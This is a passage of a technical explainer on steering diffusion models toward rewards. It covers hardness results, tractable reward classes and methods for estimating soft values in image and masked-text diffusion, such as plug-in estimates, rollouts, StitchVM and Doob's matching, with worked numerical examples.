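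For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, two of the 16 sign patterns balance, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, and each has an exponentiated reward of 1. Every other pattern has a signed sum at least 2 away from zero, so its exponentiated reward is at most $e^{-36}$. In general, an unbalanced pattern's sum is at least 1 away from zero, and the factor d + 5 is large enough that all the unbalanced patterns together receive less than half a percent of the target probability if a balanced one exists. We can therefore solve PARTITION by running the sampler, rounding its output to signs and checking whether the signed sum is zero. The check succeeds more than 90 percent of the time if the list has a solution, and never if it doesn't.

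PARTITION is NP-hard, so an efficient sampler would imply that NP is contained in BPP. That is, randomised algorithms could quickly solve, with a small chance of error, every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few researchers believe this is possible.

Both the base model and the reward are simple. The signs are independent, so a perfect denoiser predicts each one separately, and the reward depends on a single number. The soft value is hard to compute because, once the sampler has fixed some of the signs, it depends on whether the remaining numbers can cancel the sum so far, which is another PARTITION problem.

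The theorem's proof uses a reward with exponentially large coefficients, because PARTITION is hard only when its numbers are that large. For small numbers, a table of reachable sums solves it quickly. The proof therefore does not exclude an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the coefficients. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely but leave the question open.

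### Hard and easy measurements

Earlier hardness results involve many directions but don't need enormous coefficients. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Each output of the base model contains a random string s and the value f(s). Generating such pairs is easy, but if the reward fixes f(s), the sampler has to invert f to find a matching s.

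The construction must also keep denoising easy, or the hardness might come from the base model. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode f(s) in a fine grid pattern. At high noise the pattern disappears, so a network has nothing to infer from it. At low noise s is readable, so a network can compute f(s) from it. A network of moderate size can approximate the correct prediction at every noise level, yet steering takes more than polynomial time if one-way functions exist. Sequential Monte Carlo, which carries many samples forward together, would need more than polynomially many samples.

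Steering toward a measurement is sometimes easy, even when the reward involves every pixel. Suppose y is a photograph with independent Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ on each pixel, and the goal is to sample the clean photographs that could have produced it. This is an ordinary denoising problem, so the base model can solve it by starting from $\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\,y$ instead of pure noise, at the step t where $(1-\bar\gamma_t)/\bar\gamma_t=s^2$, and running the usual reverse steps.

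*Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) extends this idea to measurements that are more precise in some directions than in others. Its method, tilted transport, exactly converts the problem into sampling a noisier image given sharper measurements. The base model's reverse steps then denoise that image. Bruna and Han prove conditions under which the noisier image's distribution has a single peak, which makes it easy to sample.

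For a base model of independent random signs and the reward $-\tfrac12x^\top Qx$ (with α = 1), efficiency depends on the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q, which measures how much the reward's curvature varies with direction. The method is efficient when the gap is below 1. Bruna and Han cite a proof that no general efficient sampler exists for gaps above 2 unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly with false "no" answers as the only possible error. Weaker evidence suggests that the difficulty starts just above 1. Replacing each sign pattern with a narrow Gaussian cloud does not remove the difficulty, so discrete outputs are not the cause.

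### Convex rewards that depend on a few directions

In a follow-up, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), Moitra and colleagues extend the positive result from quadratics to any convex reward that depends on k directions. Write $r(x)/\alpha=f(Ax)$, where the matrix A turns an image into k numbers. Let R be a bound on the length of Ax over all outputs of the base model, and let L be the steepest slope of f, the most it can change per unit of distance. The running time is polynomial in d and in

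$$M=(1+4LR)^k$$

The algorithm chooses at most M points so that every location in the ball of radius R is within 1/(2L) of one of them, and takes the tangent plane to f at each point. A convex function never lies below its tangent planes, and with this spacing the highest plane is at most 1 below f. The sum of the planes' exponentials, multiplied by e, is therefore an upper bound on exp(f). Each plane is a linear reward, so steering by this bound again means sampling a mixture of linearly steered distributions. A rejection step then corrects for the difference between the bound and exp(f) by keeping each finished output with probability exp(f) divided by the bound. This probability is at least 1/(eM).

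If L = 2 and R = 3, then 1 + 4LR = 25. With one direction, 25 planes are enough and the sampler needs at most 68 proposals on average. With two directions, the limits are 625 planes and about 1,700 proposals. Drawing from the unsteered base model and rejecting would also work, but f can vary by up to 2LR = 12 across the ball, so it might take $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, draws. By these worst-case limits, the tangent planes save proposals for up to three directions, but with four the limit rises to about a million. Halving α doubles L, which raises the base of the power from 25 to 49 but squares the worst-case number of draws for plain rejection.

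### Moving outputs instead of reweighting them

The target distribution follows from using KL divergence to measure how far a steered model strays. Moitra and colleagues also consider squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance over which outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The best sampler under this objective draws y from the base model and replaces it with the x that maximises

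$$r(x)-\lambda\|x-y\|^2$$

where λ is the price of moving.

Their one-dimensional example has a base distribution with two equal modes, at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward $-0.15(x-2)^2$. With α = 1, the KL target raises the right mode's share from 50 to about 89 percent and shifts the left mode only slightly, to about −1.49. With λ = 0.15, the transport version moves every y to 1 + y/2. Each mode keeps half the outputs, but the left one moves to 0 and both become half as wide.

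The average reward rises from −1.27 to about −0.26 with the KL target and −0.32 with transport, but the samples are quite different. Half of the transported samples cluster around 0, where the base density is only about 3 percent of its peak. For images, such a point might blend two pictures in a way the base model would almost never generate.

Replacing KL with a transport distance also changes which rewards are tractable. Concave rewards, including the negative quadratics that are hard for KL, become easy because finding the best x is a convex optimisation problem. Convex quadratics with many directions are hard under both measures. The transport method solves a different problem, so it does not make the KL target easier to sample. It also has no direct equivalent for text, which would first need a useful measure of distance between sentences.

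### Masked text and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hardness proofs that use random signs apply directly to masked models. A pattern of d signs is a sequence of d tokens from a two-token vocabulary, and a perfect masked model of random patterns gives each token probability one half at every masked position.

The positive result for linear rewards does not carry over to masked diffusion. Suppose the base model samples uniformly from the codewords of a linear error-correcting code. Given any visible symbols, we can use linear algebra to tell whether each masked symbol is determined or equally likely to be any symbol, so a perfect masked denoiser is easy to build. Let the reward be the number of positions that match a received message, which is a sum of separate token scores. At a low enough temperature, sampling from the target finds the codeword closest to the message, which is an NP-hard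 problem. The Gaussian shift avoids this difficulty only by assuming a perfect denoiser for noisy codewords, which would be hard to compute.

Many lower bounds in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables, n. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a 3-SAT algorithm. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the algorithm's running time as roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis.

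The hardness results for random signs all assume only that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, not the hypothesis. The new running time is still far above polynomial, so it does not contradict this assumption. P versus NP remains open, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes.

Other bounds for discrete models count queries and need no such conjecture. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers samplers that can only draw next tokens from a left-to-right model and query the estimated values of prefixes. In the worst case, these samplers need time exponential in the text's length unless the estimates nearly satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

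The refutation does weaken a stronger theorem of Gupta and colleagues. They prove that if some one-way function on m bits takes time exponential in m to invert, then steering toward m measurements also takes exponential time, so plain rejection sampling is close to the best possible. They mention functions in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits as candidates for a version with shallow networks. Inverting such a function is a satisfiability problem in m variables, so the new algorithm inverts it in less than exponential time. The stronger theorem now needs a function with a more complex circuit.

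### Real models and imperfect denoisers

The hardness theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that works for every base model and every reward of a given type. They do not show that steering a particular image model toward prettier pictures is hard. Gupta and colleagues observe that people routinely approximate this kind of sampling with decent results, and conclude that any theory of why it works must make assumptions about the data. Some text rewards are closer to the hard cases, because satisfying a reward that checks a Sudoku grid or runs a program's tests can itself be a search problem.

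The positive theorems don't cover most practical cases either, because a neural reward model is generally neither linear nor a convex function of a few directions.

These results are less certain when the denoiser makes errors. Training keeps the errors small on average over the noisy images that arise under the base model, but a steered sampler may produce others. For example, at $\bar\gamma_t=0.01$, the linear method shifts the network's input by 9.9 times b/α, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 1. Unless b/α is small, the network receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

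Moitra and colleagues call the effect of such errors on steering largely an open question. Bruna and Han begin to analyse it for tilted transport. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, go further for rewards that only forbid some outputs, bounding the final error in terms of the errors in the denoiser and in the estimated steering term. For masked models, an imperfect denoiser can slow sampling even without a reward. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) constructs slightly inaccurate denoisers with which any sampler needs at least on the order of d/log d network passes to generate d tokens, which removes most of the benefit of filling many blanks at once.

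## Estimating the value of a partly denoised image

The soft value can't be computed exactly for most image rewards, so the sampler has to estimate it. Estimators differ greatly in how much compute they need, and the common ones become unreliable at high noise, as *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) notes.

The estimators all assume that the base model's completions of $x_t$ follow the posterior of the clean image given $x_t$, which is the distribution of clean images that could have produced $x_t$ in training. This holds if the denoiser is accurate and the sampler takes small steps with fresh noise.

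### The reward at the posterior mean

The cheapest estimator scores the one-step prediction $\hat x_0(x_t)$, which is the mean of the posterior. Many networks do not output this mean directly. They predict the added noise, or the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Tweedie's formula converts one into the other. The density of noisy images at time t is

$$p_t(x_t)=\int p(x_0)\,\mathcal N\!\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\,x_0,\ (1-\bar\gamma_t)I\big)\,dx_0$$

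Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $x_t$ multiplies it by $(\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\,x_0-x_t)/(1-\bar\gamma_t)$. Dividing the result by $p_t(x_t)$ turns the integral into an average over the posterior:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\;\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]-x_t}{1-\bar\gamma_t}$$

Solving for the average gives Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]=\frac{x_t+(1-\bar\gamma_t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}}$$

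A network that predicts the noise outputs an estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ of $-\sqrt{1-\bar\gamma_t}\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, so the prediction becomes $\hat x_0=(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\gamma_t}\,\hat\varepsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}$. The plug-in estimate of the soft value is then

$$v_t(x_t)\approx r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

The plug-in estimate takes one pass through the denoiser and one through the reward model, plus one through the decoder if the diffusion model works on compressed codes. The sampler needs the denoiser pass anyway for its next step from $x_t$. The plug-in remains popular because it requires so little computation. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) adopts it because value networks are often hard to train. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TILT*, still use it for a reward that they compute from the diffusion model itself.

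### Two errors in the plug-in

The plug-in can be badly wrong even with a perfect denoiser. Suppose the finished image is a single number, either −1 or +1, and the current noisy state leaves both equally likely. Let α = 1 and let the reward be

$$r(x)=-4(1-x^2)$$

Both endings have reward 0, so the true exponentiated value is 1. But the posterior mean is 0, which has reward −4, so the plug-in estimate is $e^{-4}$, about 0.018. A sampler using this estimate would give the state about 1/55 of the correct weight.

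Part of the problem is the order of operations. The soft value exponentiates the reward of each ending and then averages, whereas the plug-in averages the endings first. The reward $r(x)=2x$ isolates this error. It is linear, so the reward of the mean equals the mean reward, which is 0. Yet the soft value is $\log\frac{e^2+e^{-2}}{2}$, or 1.33. An expansion in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* gives the size of this gap when the reward varies little compared with α. In terms of the temperature, it reads

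$$v_t(x_t)=\mathbb E[r(x_0)\mid x_t]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}[r(x_0)\mid x_t]}{2\alpha}+\dots$$

For the reward 2x and α = 4, the variance term is 0.5 and the exact soft value is 0.48.

The other error comes from scoring something that is not a finished image. This base model never outputs 0, so a reward model's training would not determine its score there. The rewards $-4(1-x^2)$, 0 and $4(1-x^2)$ agree on −1 and +1, so they define the same target distribution, but their plug-in values are 0.018, 1 and 55. With photographs, the counterpart of 0 is a blurry average of several different pictures. A reward model trained on sharp images may give it a lower score for blur that later steps would remove, or it may respond less predictably.

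Both errors shrink as the noise falls, because the clean images that remain possible become more alike. Their rewards then vary less, and their average looks more like a finished image. In the two-point example with the reward $-4(1-x^2)$, the posterior mean is $\tanh\big(\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\,x_t/(1-\bar\gamma_t)\big)$. At the state $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}$, where a clean +1 would land if the sampled noise were zero, the true exponentiated value is 1 at every noise level.

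| Remaining signal $\bar\gamma_t$ | Probability of +1 | Posterior mean | Plug-in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leftover blur will affect a reward that depends on fine texture for longer than it affects this smooth one. The problem can be even worse with discrete data. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) found that the single-prediction estimate in a DNA model was significantly biased even in the final stages of sampling.

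*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a usable reward at every noise level during fine-tuning, including the early steps, by adding known noise to a clean image and reconstructing the image from the noisy version. A sampler can't do this because it doesn't yet have the clean image.

### Averaging over quick completions

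A natural repair is to score several possible endings instead of their mean. Given n completions $x_0^{(1)},\dots,x_0^{(n)}$ of the same state, the Monte Carlo estimate is

$$\hat v_t(x_t)=\alpha\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\big(r(x_0^{(i)})/\alpha\big)\right)$$

The completions must take little compute to generate. Adding Gaussian noise to the posterior mean can fail, as the two-point example shows. A Gaussian with the correct mean (0) and variance (1) gives an infinite average there, because the formula $-4(1-x^2)$ rewards values beyond ±1 and its exponential grows faster than the Gaussian's tails fall. So a quick completion has to resemble a finished output, and matching the posterior's mean and variance is not enough.

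*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) lists two better sources for the estimate that recent methods use: a solver that finishes the image in a few large steps, and a flow map, which is a network distilled to jump ahead in one pass. Running ten randomised four-step completions takes 40 denoiser passes, ten decoder passes and ten reward evaluations in total.

Sampling more completions only removes the random part of the error. If the quick solver produces duller images than the full sampler, the estimate converges to the wrong value however many completions it averages. More completions did help in the DNA study, which drew them from an approximation to the posterior and compared the estimates with a reference from full rollouts. The error fell steadily as the number of completions rose from 5 to 50, and it was well below that of the single prediction.

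### Full rollouts

Running the base model's remaining steps removes the bias of the quick solver. A rollout from $x_t$ takes t network passes, so ten rollouts from the middle of a 50-step sampler take 250. Ten rollouts from every intermediate state along one path take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 12,250 passes, compared with 50 for generating the image once. A sampler that compares several candidates at each step needs several times as many.

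With rollouts, only sampling error remains, but for soft values it can be severe. Write $w=\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)$. The average of w over the rollouts is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is correct for any n. Its logarithm is not, because the logarithm is concave: an average that comes out too low reduces the logarithm by more than an equally large overshoot raises it. For large n,

$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac{\alpha}{2n}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathbb E[w]^2},\qquad \text{standard deviation}\approx\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w)}}{\mathbb E[w]}$$

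The bias and variance of the estimate both depend on how unequal the weights are, and rare high-reward completions make them very unequal. Suppose that one completion in a hundred has reward 5 and the rest have reward 0, with α = 1. The rare completion then has weight 148 and the others have weight 1. The average weight is 2.47, with 60 percent of it coming from the rare completion, and the soft value is 0.91. Ten rollouts miss the rare completion 90 percent of the time, and the estimate is then exactly 0. If they include it once, the estimate is 2.76. The mean estimate is 0.27. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimated average weight to a tenth of the true average would take about 3,500 rollouts.

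Lowering the temperature increases the bias. At α = 0.5 the soft value rises to 2.70, but the estimate from ten rollouts is still 0 nine times in ten. The bias is largest for states whose value depends on an unlikely success, so a sampler that compares these logarithms will tend to abandon these promising states for safer but mediocre ones. A method that needs only the exponentiated value can use the plain average and avoid the bias, though not the variance.

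The same pattern appears in practice. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sampled 1,000 completions at each step of generating a text and found that their rewards varied widely at every step. When the reward was toxicity, a few rare toxic completions caused sharp spikes in the estimates.

If the base sampler adds no noise after the start, every state has only one completion, so a single rollout gives its soft value exactly. Otherwise, later estimates can reuse earlier rollouts. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) stores rollouts in a tree and passes each one's final reward back to all the earlier states on its path.

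### Training a network on noisy images

A value network spreads the computation for averaging across many images. Training scores each clean image $x_0$ once, adds noise with the forward formula to get $x_t$, and fits the network to predict the score from $x_t$, so it needs no rollouts. A single score gives little information about the average, but squared error again pulls the prediction toward the average score over the posterior.

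A network trained on r learns the mean reward, while one trained on exp(r/α) learns the exponentiated soft value, which the target distribution requires. However, the rare large labels that make rollout estimates unreliable also make training on exp(r/α) noisy, and the network has to be retrained whenever α changes. Uehara and colleagues discuss this kind of regression alongside soft Q-learning, which instead uses the soft Bellman equation to fit the value at each noise level to the network's own values one step later.

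The source of the clean images matters as well. If they come from a dataset, the network learns the average reward over dataset images that could lie behind $x_t$, while the sampler needs the average over images the base model would generate. Write q for the distribution of the dataset images, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ for the two distributions after noising to time t. If the reward never exceeds B in size, Kim bounds the average error in the mean reward by

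$$B\sqrt{2\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\big]}$$

The bracket is zero for a clean image. It grows with the noise and reaches the full divergence between p and q at pure noise, where $x_t$ contains no information about the image and the network can only return the dataset's average reward. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes this mismatch by training on the base model's own samples, but these must be generated first. The method also never differentiates the reward, so it works with simulators and other scores that have no gradient.

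### The Stitched Value Model

Training a value network to score images as accurately as a large reward model normally takes a lot of data. The Stitched Value Model (StitchVM), published in May 2026, avoids most of that training by joining parts of two existing networks. A small new layer connects the first layers of a diffusion model, which can already process noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model, which can already evaluate image features.

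The procedure first chooses which layer of the diffusion model to connect to which layer of the reward model. For 200 images, it records the features at each layer of the diffusion model when given a noisy version, and the features in the first four blocks of the reward model when given the clean one. For every pair of layers, it uses least squares to fit the linear map that best predicts the reward model's features from the diffusion model's. It connects the models at the pair with the smallest error, using the fitted map as a new layer between them. A short round of training on unlabelled images then adjusts the new layer and the rest of the reward model, with the diffusion layers frozen, so that the stitched network's output for a noisy image matches the original reward model's output for the clean one.

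For CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, this takes about 10 GPU-hours at a resolution of 512 × 512. At 1024 × 1024, the totals for three reward models range from 24 to 32 GPU-hours.

Accuracy depends on the noise level and the task. The table gives results for two reward models stitched to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. CLIP has to pick the right caption for an image, and HPSv3 predicts which images people prefer. The noise levels are converted to the remaining signal $\bar\gamma_t$.

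| Remaining signal $\bar\gamma_t$ | CLIP, right caption ranked first (%) | HPSv3, preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model, clean image) | 57.9 | 85.5 |
| 0.99 | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| 0.9 | 56.2 | 84.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.1 | 32.5 | 80.9 |
| 0.012 | 3.7 | 75.7 |

Heavy noise degrades a reward model's judgements of overall appeal far less than its judgements of how well an image matches a specific caption. Some of the decline is unavoidable because an image that is nearly pure noise does not determine its caption, so even an exact value function would fail the caption test. The benchmarks therefore measure how much of the reward model's skill remains rather than the error in its value estimates. They also use existing images with noise added, which may differ from the partly denoised images that a steered sampler produces.

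StitchVM trains a network to predict the mean reward because training on the soft value was less stable. The mean reward leaves out the variance term, which is largest at high noise. In the example with one good ending in a hundred, a network that predicted the mean reward perfectly would output 0.05, while the soft value is 0.91.

When the sampler follows the gradient of the value, the plug-in estimate requires a backward pass through the reward model, the decoder and the denoiser. In steering experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, replacing it with StitchVM cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56 to 26 gigabytes. The score under HPSv2, the reward that guided the sampler, rose from 0.335 to 0.348.

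Kim reran this comparison with the official StitchVM code and found a similar speed-up, with the time falling from 54.5 to 17.8 seconds. Quality improved less consistently. HPSv2 rose only from 0.361 to 0.366, and on another image model, FLUX.1-dev, it was lower with StitchVM than with the plug-in. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt specifies, StitchVM scored 0.647 on the Medium model, below both the plug-in (0.711) and the unsteered model (0.694). Kim was testing a competing method, which evaluates the same value network at a predicted, less noisy state, but the speed figures are close enough to the original ones that the rerun deserves some weight.

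StitchVM did better in its own tests when used to choose between candidates. A sampler with four particles drew two possible next states for each particle and kept the one with the higher estimated value. Compared with the same sampler using the plug-in and one candidate per particle, this raised GenEval from 0.62 to 0.69 on the Medium model and from 0.68 to 0.70 on the Large one. Part of that gain may come from the extra candidates, but they are practical because scoring them takes little extra compute. The network's diffusion layers do computation that the next denoising step needs anyway.

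### Doob's matching

StitchVM has no guarantee about the distribution of the steered samples. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a different learned value. In probability theory, the exponentiated soft value, $\exp(v_t(x_t)/\alpha)$, is called Doob's h-function, $h_t(x_t)$.

An image sampler usually steers by the gradient of $\log h_t$, and a network can fit $h_t$ closely while getting its gradient wrong. The function $\sin(nx)/n$ is a simple illustration. As n grows it approaches zero everywhere, but its slope keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Ordinary regression does nothing to prevent such ripples, so Chang and colleagues add a penalty on the gradient and minimise

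$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(h(x_t)-e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\big)^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla h(x_t)\|^2\big]$$

A large λ flattens the function too much, and a small λ doesn't remove the ripples. Training needs samples from the base model and their rewards, but not the gradient of the reward.

The theorem assumes that pixel values are bounded and that exp(r/α) lies between two positive constants. With N training samples in d dimensions and λ set to $N^{-2/(d+8)}$, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient of $\log h_t$ is at most

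$$C\,(1-\bar\gamma_t)^{-4}\,N^{-2/(d+8)}\log^4 N$$

If the base model's score is also accurate enough, the steered samples converge to the target distribution in Wasserstein distance. No comparable result exists for the plug-in, whose bias does not go away with more data.

But the rate is very slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 32 times as many samples in two dimensions and about $10^{16}$ times as many in a hundred. If the data lie in a linear subspace, its dimension replaces d in the exponent, but photographs lie in one only roughly. The constant C also depends on the range of exp(r/α). For rewards between 0 and 5, the largest weight is 148 times the smallest at α = 1 and 22,000 times at α = 0.5. The first factor grows without limit as the image becomes clean, so the sampler has to stop slightly early. The theorem shows that the method targets the right distribution,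 but not that a network that is practical to train gets close to it.

The experiments are more encouraging, at least in two dimensions. Chang and colleagues trained a small network on 80,000 samples from mixtures of Gaussians, where they could sample the target directly. The table shows the Wasserstein distance to the target for two arrangements of the Gaussians (lower is better).

| Method | Grid of nine clouds | Ring of eight clouds |
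|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 2.42 | 3.44 |
| Gradient of the plug-in | 18.68 | 10.32 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo (DAS) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Doob's matching | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The plug-in did much worse than no steering. Its average reward on the grid was −431, compared with −10 for the base model, so at least some of its samples must have ended far outside the mixture. The cause looks like numerical instability on top of a biased value estimate, and a smaller guidance step might have avoided some of the instability.

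The gap between the methods is smaller on real images. Chang and colleagues restored blurred or partly hidden photographs of flowers at 128 × 128 pixels, with a reward for agreement with the visible data. Across 40 test images, Doob's matching beat the plug-in on every task and measure. For Gaussian blur, its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 27.4 decibels, compared with 25.5 for the plug-in. These tests compare each result with the original photograph, which is a reasonable way to check restoration but does not measure whether the samples follow the target distribution.

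### When each estimator is worth its cost

Late in generation, the image is nearly finished and the prediction is sharp, so an estimate that takes more compute would return almost the same number as the plug-in. Earlier, when the prediction is blurry, the plug-in makes most sense for rewards that depend on colour or layout, which blur preserves fairly well.

When a reward is unreliable on blurry images, quick completions are the next thing to try, provided good completions are not too rare. If only one in a hundred scores well, a sample of ten will usually include no good ones, and a larger α or more candidates would be a better use of compute.

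Full rollouts suit small base models. They also suit simulator rewards, which have no reward network to stitch. They are the natural reference for checking an estimator that needs less compute on a few states before relying on it.

A value network saves compute overall only if it is used repeatedly. Training StitchVM for HPSv2 at 1024 × 1024 took 32.3 GPU-hours, and it saved about 36 seconds per image compared with computing the gradient of the plug-in. If the GPUs are comparable, the time saved matches the training time after roughly 3,200 images. The saving per image is smaller compared with a sampler that only scores candidates without computing gradients, so it takes more images to make up the training time. A network for the mean reward can be used at any temperature, whereas Doob's matching needs new training for each reward and each α.

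It may be best not to steer in the very first steps. For samplers that add plenty of fresh noise later, the soft value is nearly constant in these steps, so the errors of any estimator can easily exceed the real differences between states. The difficult steps come just afterwards, when the sampler is determining the image's layout and the plug-in estimate is still poor. A learned value can help most in those steps, and StitchVM used candidate selection only in about the first 40 percent of the steps.

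## Estimating the value of a partly masked text

An ordinary reward model needs complete text to score, so the sampler must first fill in the blanks using the network's probabilities. It can take the most likely token at each blank, draw tokens at random, or keep running the base model until no blanks are left. A network trained to predict the reward directly from partly masked text can avoid this step.

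The two-token example shows how far each estimate is from the truth. The base model writes AA and BB with probability 0.4 each and AB and BA with probability 0.1 each. With α = 1, exp(r/α) is 9 for AB and 1 for the rest. The table gives each estimate of the exponentiated soft value in the limit of many samples.

| Estimate | "A, mask" | Both tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 2.6 | 1.8 |
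| Likeliest token at each blank | 1 | 1 or 9 |
| Exponential of the mean reward, tokens drawn independently | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Mean of the exponentiated rewards, tokens drawn independently | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Mean of the exponentiated rewards, rollouts of one token per step | 2.6 | 1.8 |

### The likeliest token at each blank

In VGAS, Kim scores a partly masked text by the reward of a single completion, which puts the most probable token in every blank:

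$$v_t(x_t)\approx r\big(\arg\max_{x_0}\hat p(x_0\mid x_t)\big)$$

This takes one network pass, which the sampler needs anyway for its next step, and one reward evaluation. It involves no random draws.

From "A, mask", the completion is AA, so the estimate is 1 instead of 2.6. The estimate is too low because it ignores AB, which has a probability of only 0.2 but contributes 1.8 of the 2.6. The state "B, mask" also gets an estimate of 1, so a sampler that relies on this score chooses the first token 50–50, as it would with no look-ahead.

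When both tokens are masked, A and B are tied at each position. A tiny change in the network's output can then switch the completion between AB, worth 9, and a text worth 1, so the estimate can be unstable even though it is deterministic.

Filling each blank with its most likely token can also produce an unlikely text. Suppose two blanks hold "Harry Potter" with probability 0.4, "Star Wars" with 0.3 and "Star Trek" with 0.3. The most likely first word is "Star" and the most likely second word is "Potter", so the reward model scores "Star Potter", which has probability zero.

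*Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* bounds one part of the error. Let L be the most that changing a single token can change the reward, let $\hat x_0$ be the likeliest-token completion, and let X be a completion with each token drawn independently from the network's prediction. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[r(X)]-r(\hat x_0)\,\big|\le L\sum_{\ell\ \text{masked}}\Big(1-\max_v \hat p^{\,\ell}(v\mid x_t)\Big)$$

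For "A, mask", L is log 9 and the network is 80 percent sure of its top token, so the bound is 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.44. This equals the gap between the mean reward, 0.44, and the reward of AA, 0. But the soft value is 0.96, and the theorem does not cover the gap between the mean reward and the soft value. With 100 blanks at 80 percent confidence, the bound grows to 20L, which is useful only if no single token changes the reward much.

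The same paper uses this score in a tree search that fills one blank with several alternative tokens and compares the resulting texts. To avoid running the network on each text, it fills the remaining blanks from the prediction made before the new token was added, so the new token has no effect on how they are filled. In the two-token example, revealing an A should raise the probability of a second A from 0.5 to 0.8, but the old prediction keeps it at 0.5.

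Reusing old predictions achieved similar scores with fewer passes. When the reward was grammatical acceptability, the search with reused predictions scored 84.2 with four passes per step and 93.3 with eight. Making a fresh prediction for every alternative took ten passes to reach 84.3. Leaving the new token out of the score gave 74.4 with four passes. This experiment tests whether the search finds texts with high rewards, which requires ranking the alternatives well. Ranking them is easier than estimating their soft values.

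### Drawing K completions

A sampler can also draw K completions from the same network output, choosing each token independently, and average their exponentiated rewards:

$$\exp\!\big(v_t(x_t)/\alpha\big)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\exp\!\big(r(x_0^{(k)})/\alpha\big)$$

*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) uses this estimator. Extra completions require more reward evaluations but no additional passes through the diffusion model.

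"A, mask" has only one blank left, so drawing tokens independently introduces no bias, and the expected estimate is the correct 2.6. Individual estimates differ from this only because of sampling noise. With K = 4, the draws contain no B 41 percent of the time, which makes the estimate 1. With K = 16, this happens 3 percent of the time.

Ou, Pani and Li (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting*, average the rewards before exponentiating. For "A, mask" this converges to $e^{0.44}=1.55$, because a mean reward gives too little weight to a rare good ending. Drawing more completions increases the bias. With one draw, the two formulas agree and the expected estimate is 2.6. It falls to 1.96 with two draws and 1.73 with four. In return, the estimate varies less. Ou and colleagues also multiply the estimated reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1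 during generation, so the unreliable early estimates have less influence.

When both tokens are masked, independent draws produce AB a quarter of the time instead of a tenth, and the average of the exponentiated rewards converges to 3.0 instead of 1.8. This factorisation error remains however large K is. The exponentiated mean reward is closer here, at 1.73, but only because its bias happens to offset most of the factorisation error.

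An error in the value of the fully masked text does no harm by itself, because every text starts there. Errors do harm when the texts being compared have blanks that depend on each other in different ways. Suppose each of the last two tokens is equally likely to be A or B, but the tokens are independent in one text and always match in another. Sampling the two tokens independently gives both texts an estimated value of 3.0, but the text with matching tokens can never end in AB, so its true value is 1.

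The exact value is 1.8 if the base model reveals one token at a time and 3.0 if it fills both blanks in one step.

### How much a larger K helps

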